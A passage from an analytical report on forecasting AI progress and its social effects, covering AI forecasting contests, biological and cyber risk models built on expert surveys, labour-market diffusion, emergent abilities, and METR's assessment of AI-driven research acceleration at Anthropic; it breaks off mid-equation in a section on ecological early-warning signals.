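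A programme can still learn something by asking short-term questions on which people with rival long-term views disagree. Suppose one group expects AGI by 2035 and gives a 40 percent chance that the 80 percent horizon will exceed six hours by a certain date, while another expects AGI after 2060 and gives a 10 percent chance. If the event happens, it favours the first group by four to one, and someone who had trusted both equally should now give 80 percent weight to the first and 20 percent to the second. That update is justified only if each group's long-term forecast follows from the same reasoning as its short-term one. Forecasters' written reasons help to check this, and LEAP's participants had supplied 1.7 million words of them by the time of Murphy and colleagues' paper.

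### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on short questions. The leading systems search for news, work out how often similar events have occurred and combine the answers of several models. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the companies involved, estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. He also finds that the systems sometimes misapply probability or show too much confidence, and that they can't open some web pages.

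The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. It generates dataset questions automatically from statistical series and takes market questions from prediction platforms. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one by Cassi AI ranked above them on market questions. Harford's newspaper column *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟* gives accuracy scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI and 62.8 for ordinary people.

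Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects that the human scores date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

A more serious worry is that entrants may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows them the current price, and the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than they would have by repeating the price they were given. None, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the price once he allowed for the number of tests. This matters for tracking AI because many of the relevant questions have no market to copy.

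Metaculus runs a separate contest between AI systems and its Pro Forecasters, and scores each side against the other, with zero meaning a tie. The AI team scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either side could be ahead by six points. In February, Metaculus (2026) had cited projections that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027. Those projections were for single models with a standard prompt, while the summer team pooled the ten best systems. A team of all 274 systems scored −12.1, so the score depended heavily on which forecasts were averaged. Four Pros still scored higher than every individual system.

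An AI also won the Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal contest, on 5 September 2026. These live contests are better evidence than tests on past events, because the answers to those may appear in a system's training data or search results. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites this problem as a reason to doubt several claims of AI superiority.

Forecasts about policy are usually conditional, meaning they give the probability of one event if another occurs. In a test by the institute, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The test took place about a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, according to that article. Even a correct conditional forecast may not show the effect of a policy. Suppose a dangerous model carries a 40 percent risk of a major attack if governments do nothing and 30 percent if they restrict it, while an ordinary model carries 5 percent.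 If most models are ordinary and governments restrict only dangerous ones, the chance of an attack is 30 percent with a restriction and much lower without one, so restrictions appear to cause attacks even though they reduce the risk.

Asking about dangerous models separately, with and without the restriction, would show the true benefit of 10 points. Ten such yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel, but an AI system could handle them. Nobody can check most of the answers, because only one combination happens. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

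## Estimating social consequences

Even an exact forecast of when AI models will match expert virologists isn't enough to estimate how many more epidemics to expect. That number also depends on who can use the models, how many of those people want to cause an epidemic, how much the models improve their chances, and how well everyone else responds.

### The chain from capability to effect

The chain has five links, starting with capability. Access is who can obtain the system, and uptake is how many of those people use it for the purpose in question. Effect per use is the change each use makes, and society's response is what others do to limit or adapt to it. In simple cases, the yearly effect is a product:

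effect = people with access × share who use it × effect per use × share that the response doesn't prevent

A more capable model usually makes each use more effective, so capability enters this formula mainly through the effect per use. No single discipline covers every step from capability to social consequences.

| Link | Biological attack | Cyber attack | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Virology | Computer security | AI testing, with specialists from each occupation |
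| Access | Research on AI safeguards; regulation of DNA suppliers | Research on AI safeguards and criminal markets | Industrial economics |
| Uptake | Terrorism studies | Criminology and threat intelligence | Management research and business surveys |
| Effect per use | Laboratory trials and epidemiology | Studies of past attacks and losses | Productivity trials |
| Society's response | Public health and policing | Network defence | Labour economics and law |

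Leaving out a link in the causal chain can change the estimate by orders of magnitude. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that about 89,000 people could already engineer a dangerous virus but, based on terrorism research, that fewer than one in a million of them would try in a given year. An analyst without the second estimate might treat all 89,000 as potential attackers.

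Forecasters who ignore how defenders respond would count every software flaw a model can find as a future break-in, although the software's owner may use the same model to find and fix the flaw first. Similarly, someone who ignores how widely people use AI at work might have expected GPT-4 to change Danish employment by early 2024, but researchers found hardly any effect.

### The 2025 forecasts of biological risk

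*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed existing research in December 2024 and concluded that studies of how AI affects biological risk were often speculative or limited in method. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gave numerical estimates of this effect, based on a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78 percent had a doctorate.

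Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated that chance again, assuming each of 13 results that language models might achieve by early 2026. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix problems in virology experiments.

| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
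|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Because the question counts only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent increases expected deaths from at least 300 to at least 1,500 a year. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

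Under the package of safeguards, AI companies would keep the weights of frontier models private and prevent jailbreaking, the use of clever prompts to get round a model's restrictions. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. The median expert thought the package would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the 0.4 percent figure soon after the 1.5 percent figure, but the institute's summary ties the 0.4 percent to the influenza scenario. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't measure what safeguards would achieve after a high score on the virology test.

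Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. Tests by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, showed that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years early.

A later survey makes it doubtful that the yearly risk is now 1.5 percent. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the institute's survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3's result. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3 percent, even though the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two groups contained different people, so the surveys don't show that anyone changed their mind. But if the virology test were as informative as the first group thought, the second group's estimate should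 have been much higher.

The second group also predicted the results of the laboratory trial described earlier. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the novices with language models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12 percent of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2 and 6.6 percent. Virologists were furthest off, forecasting 40 and 30 percent. Forecasters overestimated how much models would help a beginner in a laboratory, although they had underestimated how soon models would do well on a written test.

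Both results can be right, because knowing how to fix an experiment is a different skill from carrying it out by hand. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with limited training in biology could perform at or above expert level with help from language models, but the tasks were done at a computer.

After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent. The institute also asked them to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with language models and 5 percent without. Their median estimate was 0.7 percent in that case, compared with 0.3 percent if the repeat again found no large benefit. A fivefold gain in laboratory success therefore only about doubled the estimated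 risk, which makes sense if an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid the police.

### How uncertainty builds up along the chain

Righetti estimates each link separately in a model of "lone wolf" attacks by individuals or very small groups. The model multiplies the number of people of each type by the share who could make a virus, the share who could do so without being stopped, the share who would try, and the chance that an attack starts an epidemic. Multiplying the result by the likely number of deaths gives the expected harm.

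Righetti then assumes that AI enables another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and that it also helps attackers plan. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, because most of the newly capable people have no doctorate in laboratory biology and he considers them less likely to try. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave a median increase from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

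The 90 percent range for Righetti's baseline runs from 0.02 to 1.4 percent, roughly a factor of eight or nine in either direction. Multiplying several uncertain numbers easily produces a range this wide. If four independent links are each uncertain by a factor of 3, their logarithms are each uncertain by ln 3. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(4 × (ln 3)²) = 2 ln 3 = ln 9

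The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 9. If the errors all went in the same direction, it could be wrong by a factor of 3⁴, or 81. This could happen if the same experts estimated every link and were generally too pessimistic about AI.

The formula also helps a programme decide what to study next. If one link is uncertain by a factor of 10 and three others by a factor of 2, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 13. Narrowing the most uncertain link from 10 to 5 reduces this to about 7, while eliminating the uncertainty in one of the other links reduces it only to about 12. In the biological case, another virology test may therefore be less useful than better evidence on how many people would attempt an attack.

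Wide ranges also push the mean above the median, because the true value can be far higher than the best guess but can't fall below zero. If an estimate follows a lognormal distribution and its 90 percent range runs from one-ninth of the median to nine times the median, the mean is about 2.4 times the median. A health ministry that bases its spending on the median number of deaths would prepare for less than half the expected number.

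### A cyber risk model, step by step

Cyber attacks are far more common than biological ones, so analysts have more data on them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models built for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation.

They first chose nine scenarios with help from four security experts. The scenarios differ in the attacker's resources and the target, and include ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. For each one, they split the risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. To estimate the chance of success, they divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. If an attack needs five steps that each succeed 80 percent of the time, it succeeds 33 percent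 of the time. The attack's success rate rises to 59 percent if every step improves to 90 percent, but only to 37 percent if just one does.

The team next estimated the risk with little or no use of AI, drawing on threat intelligence and past cases, and had a specialist check each risk model. To estimate the effect of AI, they chose two benchmarks as indicators, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench uses software flaws that companies have paid people to find. For one scenario, nine security experts estimated how each part of the risk would change if AI models could solve tasks of a given difficulty. They did this in a two-round Delphi study, with a discussion between the rounds. To get estimates at a larger scale, the team had language models play the part of experts.

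Finally, a computer drew values at random from each expert's ranges and multiplied them, many thousands of times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. This produces a range for the yearly damage instead of a single figure. An invented example shows the calculation for one such draw:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
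| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 |
| Expected yearly damage | $50 million | $173 million | 3.5 |

No factor rises by more than 60 percent, but the damage more than triples. Measuring only the chance of success would miss more than half of the increase. In Murray and colleagues' models, all four factors likewise contributed to the added risk, and none dominated across the scenarios. The AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues found no consistent difference in how much AI helped weak and strong attackers.

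Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The human experts disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and their disagreement about AI's effect grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the human ones but often predicted smaller increases in quantities. They also expressed less uncertainty, but simulated experts that run on similar models may share the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. This is a serious weakness because human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, and a single expert checked the simulated estimates for the rest for implausible values.

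The estimated risk also stops changing once AI can reliably do every task in the benchmarks, even if AI keeps getting better at hacking. AI is already close to that point on Cybench. The link between scores and harm can also change if defenders adopt AI faster than attackers. For now, the relative results, such as which steps of an attack AI helps most, are therefore more useful than the estimates of total risk. They can help defenders decide where to strengthen their systems and testers decide which benchmark to build next.

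### Work and economic growth

Estimates of AI's effect on jobs often start from task exposure. Researchers take a list of the tasks in each occupation, judge which ones AI could do or greatly speed up, and add up their share of the work. If an accounts clerk spends half the week on such tasks, the job is 50 percent exposed. Exposure measures AI's capability, although news reports sometimes present it as the share of jobs that will disappear.

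The same estimate of exposure to AI is compatible with job losses and job gains, because employment also depends on adoption, time saved and demand. Suppose accounts clerks spend half their hours on exposed tasks. If firms that employ half of all clerks adopt AI, and it saves 30 percent of the time on those tasks, the same work takes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 7.5 percent fewer hours. If customers want no more accounting than before, employment could fall by that much. But if cheaper accounting raises demand by 10 percent, the hours needed become 0.925 × 1.1 ≈ 1.018 times the original, a rise of nearly 2 percent.

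The estimates also don't account for how workers use the tool. Sarma and colleagues describe a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities but did substantially worse on tasks outside them. Workers in a job with many exposed tasks could therefore become less productive if they can't tell which tasks AI does well.

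Economists and AI forecasters disagree most about speed. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, which speeds up AI progress and lets AI take over still more. Under many assumptions, the model predicts only a few years between AI that slightly speeds up research and AI that can fully replace researchers. People who expect rapid change add that very capable systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that slow their own adoption.

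Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Sarma and colleagues list the obstacles that proponents of this view emphasise, including regulatory approval, legal liability, and the need to reorganise firms and build physical infrastructure. On this view, the number of people who sign up for a chatbot is weak evidence of how soon firms will reorganise their work around it.

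The speed of diffusion matters even if forecasters agree on AI's eventual effect. If AI raises output by 18 percent in total, annual growth would be about 5.7 percentage points higher for three years under fast diffusion, or about half a point higher for 30 years under slow diffusion. A labour ministry could respond to slow diffusion by adjusting school courses, but it would need emergency income support if fast diffusion put many people out of work.

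Current data fit both views. Low measured productivity could mean that AI is less useful than people think, or that firms are still at the bottom of a "productivity J-curve", where they first spend time and money on training and new procedures, which statistics count as costs, and only later produce more. The two sides disagree about whether more capable AI will remove the obstacles. For example, AI could draft an application for a new drug in minutes, but it couldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years.

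The obstacles are probably weakest inside AI companies, which can use a new model before its release and need no outside approval to change how they work. Davidson's feedback could therefore operate there while hospitals and courts change at the slower pace Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A programme could test this by measuring the delay between a capability's first appearance and its routine use in several industries. If the delay keeps shrinking as models improve, the fast view becomes more plausible for the wider economy.

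### Scenarios when probabilities can't be defended

For some questions, nobody can give a probability that others have reason to trust. Sarma and colleagues put economic forecasts in their lowest category of reliability and suggest using forecasts the way defence planners use contingencies. Planners prepare for a war they consider unlikely if it is plausible and would do great damage.

One way to build scenarios is to pick the two uncertainties that matter most and combine them. For AI these might be the speed of capability gains and the speed of diffusion:

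| | Slow diffusion | Fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Slow capability gains | Gradual change, with time to observe it | Large economic effects from modest improvements |
| Fast capability gains | Rapid progress inside laboratories, with few outward signs | Rapid change in laboratories and the economy at once |

The planners then test each policy in every scenario. Suppose a ministry compares doing nothing, a retraining scheme that it can expand quickly, and a large permanent programme. In a slow scenario, the total costs, including any harm from unemployment, are $0, $1 billion and $5 billion. In a fast one, they are $20 billion, $8 billion and $5 billion. The ministry can't say which scenario is more likely, so it calculates the most that each choice could cost above the cheapest choice in the same scenario. This worst-case regret is $15 billion for doing nothing, $3 billion for the expandable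 scheme and $5 billion for the permanent programme. The expandable scheme has the lowest regret, although it isn't the cheapest in either scenario.

This method still requires judgement about probability, because someone has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include. An extreme scenario can determine the result even if it is almost impossible. Detailed stories also tend to seem more likely than they are. A scenario with ten independent events, each 90 percent likely, has only a 35 percent chance of happening in full. Readers can therefore use a scenario like AI 2027 to test whether their plans would cope with that kind of future, without expecting every date in it to be right.

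Planners' starting assumptions also affect their advice. Sarma and colleagues cite exercises from 2024 in which participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. A programme should therefore give every group the same written definitions and dates before comparing their recommendations.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

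Once a forecast is public, people may act on it. Moore's Law began as an observation about the growing number of components on a computer chip. The semiconductor industry then used it to plan research and investment, and companies feared falling behind if they missed the target. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of rapid AI progress could work the same way by attracting money and researchers, so a company raising funds has a reason to publish optimistic ones.

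A warning can lower the risk it describes. If governments read that the yearly risk of an epidemic could reach 1.25 percent and respond with the safeguards in the institute's study, the risk may fall to 0.4 percent. Critics could later call the warning exaggerated even though it had worked. Forecasters can reduce this problem by publishing one estimate for each policy and recording which policy governments adopted. Even then, no one could tell from a single year without an epidemic whether 0.4 or 1.25 percent had been correct, since both make an epidemic very unlikely.

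Measurements can influence events too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* acknowledges that its results might draw attention to the help language models can give people with little training. It justifies publishing them on the grounds that concealing them would have left governments and biosecurity specialists less able to prepare. A programme that measures dangerous capabilities faces the same choice with each result, and can sometimes publish the size of an effect while withholding the methods that produced it.

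## Detecting tipping points in advance

Projections and risk models usually assume that the relationships they rely on will continue to hold. Those relationships could fail at a tipping point, where a small further change sets off a large, self-reinforcing or hard-to-reverse one. In AI, people use the term for three different events. A model's test score may jump from near zero to near perfect. A capability may become reliable or cheap enough to be worth using, so that many people adopt it at once. Or AI may speed up AI research so much that each improvement brings the next one sooner. These events have different causes, so a measurement that gives early warning of one may be useless for another.

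### Jumps in test scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) started a long dispute. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One example was two- and three-digit arithmetic. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across a wide range of sizes, then sharply higher at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. If dangerous skills appeared the same way, tests of today's models would give no warning of them.

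Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule often creates the jump. For example, if a task requires 20 correct steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^20.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 20-step task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
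| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

As accuracy per step rises from 90 to 99 percent, the task score rises by 70 points. At 80 percent accuracy per step, a tester who made 50 attempts would have a 56 percent chance of seeing no successes, and might conclude that the model lacked the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. Scores improved smoothly with model size when they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, and even the smaller models did better than chance when they used more test questions. They found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

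The jump is still real for anyone who needs the whole task done, since a bank transfer with 19 of 20 steps correct may go to the wrong account. But a tester who had measured accuracy per step could have predicted it. The calculation assumes that the model never repairs a mistake. If a model with 90 percent accuracy per step learned to catch and fix half of its errors, its effective accuracy would rise to 95 percent and its success rate on the 20-step task would roughly triple, even though it made as many errors as before. Testers should therefore also record how often models notice and correct their own mistakes.

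Later work suggests that scoring explains many jumps, but perhaps not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, models stayed at chance level until the loss fell below a certain value, even under scoring rules that give partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that training weaker models further on the task itself made the ability appear earlier. In some cases, this allowed the researchers to predict the jump for models trained with up to four times as much compute. That is about 13 months' notice if training compute grows 3.5-fold a year.

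### When a capability becomes worth using

A score can also rise steadily while the usefulness of the system changes abruptly. For example, a company might earn $100 from each correct answer its AI sends to a customer and lose $1,000 from each wrong one. It would break even at about 91 percent accuracy. A rise from 88 to 94 percent would turn an average loss of $32 per answer into a profit of $34, but someone tracking only the score would see an unremarkable gain of six points.

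The threshold is much lower where people can check the work quickly. If an expert needs four hours to do a job and one hour to check an AI's attempt, using AI saves time once more than a quarter of its attempts succeed. AI may therefore be worth using in programming, where automated tests catch many errors, well before it is worth using in a profession where checking takes almost as long as doing the work.

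Whether adoption surges depends on how closely users' accuracy thresholds cluster. If 1,000 firms have thresholds spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent, a five-point rise in accuracy persuades 100 of them to adopt AI. If 800 of them have thresholds between 90 and 95 percent, a rise from 90 to 95 percent persuades 800. Adoption may also be hard to reverse, because a firm that has dismissed staff or rebuilt its procedures around AI may keep using it even if accuracy later falls.

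A similar calculation applies to criminals. A fraud campaign that costs $1,000 to run and brings in $50,000 if it works is unprofitable at a success rate of 1 percent and profitable at 3 percent. For both firms and criminals, a tracking programme can estimate the break-even success rate in advance from costs and payoffs, then compare it with measured success rates. It has to repeat the calculation as prices fall, because lower prices reduce the break-even rate and a model can then reach it without improving.

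### A feedback loop in AI research

Economists have a standard way to describe how research effort produces progress. Let A be the level of AI technology, such as how much work AI can do on a fixed number of chips, and let R be research effort. Then

growth of A = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here k is a constant and λ is the return to effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as much effort only doubles the growth rate. β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. The growth rate can therefore stay constant only if research effort keeps rising.

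If AI supplies the research effort, better AI means more effort, and R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

growth of A = k · A^(λ−β)

A's growth rate rises if λ exceeds β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller, though A itself keeps rising. The table shows how long A takes to double once, three times and ten times if growth starts at one doubling a year.

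| λ − β | One doubling | Three doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.2 months | 29 months | 5.4 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 36 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 12.9 months | 45 months | 21.6 years |

In the first row, the equation gives infinite capability after about seven years, so it must stop being accurate before then. The first column matters more for early warning, because an explosive process and one that is slowing down differ by less than two months over the first doubling, which is far too little to detect in noisy data.

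Research also needs compute for experiments, which better software doesn't supply. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubled research labour and the compute for experiments stayed the same, progress would be only 46 percent faster. Doubling the speed of progress through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour.

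The supply of chips could determine whether growth accelerates. If β is 0.7 and compute rises in step with labour, the exponent on A is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and growth accelerates. If compute is fixed, the exponent is 0.55 − 0.7 = −0.15, and growth slows. A programme to detect a feedback loop therefore has to track both companies' research compute and how good their AI is at research.

### METR's study of Anthropic

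METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to find out whether such a loop has started. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, and it appeared on 5 November. Their list of what they could see, which Zvi quotes, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, counts of code, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees and met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

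The main finding is a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's capability index, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model had given a ratio of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because of the newer models. Including other companies' models, however, lowers the ratio to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and removes more than half of the extra growth.

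METR judges overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though a true ratio of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement within METR's team. According to the German translation of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR had reason to expect a smaller speedup, because research usually has diminishing returns and depends on more compute.

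METR's guess that AI causes about 80 percent of the acceleration implies the 1.7-fold speed-up mentioned earlier. If the overall acceleration were 1.3-fold or 3-fold, the extremes METR considers plausible, the same share would imply a speed-up from AI of 1.2-fold or 2.6-fold. METR rules out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a hiring spree, a trove of new data or a single breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it has lasted. That is a good argument against a one-time event, which would raise the index only once, but a weaker one if the company kept hiring and buying data throughout the year. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025.

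Anthropic's employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. It found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in the finding. Even if the finding is right, progress could continue at the new rate rather than accelerate further.

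The index may also misrepresent progress. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it covers tasks a computer or language model can grade. Anthropic's models may have improved less at messier work. But METR warns, in uncutnews.ch's translation, that growth on the index has sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects.

Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the redacted material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).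 He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

That is a reasonable concern, but readers must then rely on METR's judgement of evidence that researchers at both organisations found hard to interpret. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to models. The study is therefore much better evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up than that AI caused four fifths of the speed-up.

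### Rising inputs and weak loops

Imas and Garicano, the economists whose work Naam cites, attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Tadepalli points more specifically to compute for experiments. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but a company also uses compute to test research ideas. If AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic would have a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. After counting that increase, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. At a ratio of 1.9, AI alone would then speed up progress by a factor of less than 1.45.

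Part of this dispute is about accounting. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made it worth buying, the resulting progress could be credited to either the compute or the AI. The distinction still matters for policy because, if extra compute contributes about as much as AI does, a limit on research compute would slow progress considerably. Tadepalli concludes that his result favours that kind of regulation.

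Tom Cunningham and his co-authors raise another possibility, that AI speeds up AI research through a loop too weak to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note by Cunningham and Parker Whitfill that METR lists among its publications, discusses how strong the feedback would have to be. As a simple illustration, if a 10 percent improvement in AI led, through faster research, to a further improvement of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the total would approach 20 percent. The feedback would double the original gain and then die out. If each round produced 90 percent of the one before, the total would approach 100 percent. The process could continue without outside help only if each round were at least as large as the one before.

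If AI supplies all the research effort in the equation above, the size of each round relative to the last is f = λ/β. If other inputs keep growing steadily, feedback eventually makes growth 1/(1 − f) times as fast. A ratio of only 0.41 is enough to produce the 1.7-fold speed-up implied by METR's estimates, and growth would then settle at the new rate. METR's result is therefore compatible with a feedback loop well below the strength needed for runaway progress.

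A weak loop would leave Anthropic's index rising at about 29 points a year, while a strong one would keep increasing the rate, so the two cases should eventually look different. But if the rate climbed from 29 to 35 over the next year, the index would gain 32 points instead of 29, and one unusually good or bad model could hide that three-point difference.

### Measuring research automation

An index records the results of research, so trackers can find out earlier whether AI is taking over the work by measuring the work itself. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so output need not have risen eightfold. If coding had a weight of one third in the kind of formula Tadepalli uses, output would double (8^(1/3) = 2). Kwa tried several standard economic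 models, and in all of them coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, and others at METR disagree with its conclusion.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a lower estimate for spring 2026, with low confidence. It puts the "serial labor acceleration" at about 1.55, meaning that AI helped as much as if every employee worked 1.55 times as fast, and at about 1.75 for research engineering alone. Greenblatt's formula turns such estimates into a speed-up of research as a whole:

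| Source of the estimate | Speed-up of labour | Implied speed-up of progress with fixed research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, spring 2026 | 1.55 | 1.3 |
| Kwa's lower limit, second quarter of 2026 | 2 | 1.5 |
| The claim Redwood Research examines | 4 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | 3.9 |

For labour alone to make progress 1.7 times as fast, it would have to speed up about 2.6-fold. The staff polls imply progress almost four times as fast, about twice what the index shows, so either employees overestimated their gains or something other than labour was holding research back. The Indian Express reports that the figure of 12 was double what staff had estimated for the Claude Mythos 5 model a few months earlier. Such a change may be more informative than any single estimate, provided the same people answer the same question each time. METR (2026) had already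 criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly designed questions. It also objected that the company's argument did not account for a large acceleration before research is fully automated.

Some possible signals are visible from outside AI companies. Todd suggests watching the price of compute. If algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips, each chip can do more valuable work, and companies will pay more for it. Growing demand from ordinary customers would also raise prices, so this signal needs support from other signals. In another note on METR's list, Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for an acceleration in publicly recorded discoveries in cyber security, mathematics and algorithms. Such records don't depend on a company's cooperation, but a discovery may become public months after the research that produced it.

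### Early-warning statistics from ecology

Ecologists have tried to predict tipping points without knowing exactly what causes them. A clear lake can absorb some pollution, but beyond a certain level it turns murky and may stay murky even if the pollution falls again. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Marten Scheffer and colleagues, 2009) explains that a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Successive measurements therefore become more alike (rising autocorrelation), and the effects of separate disturbances accumulate, which increases the variance.

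A simple equation shows both effects:

x(t+1) = φ · x(t) + noise

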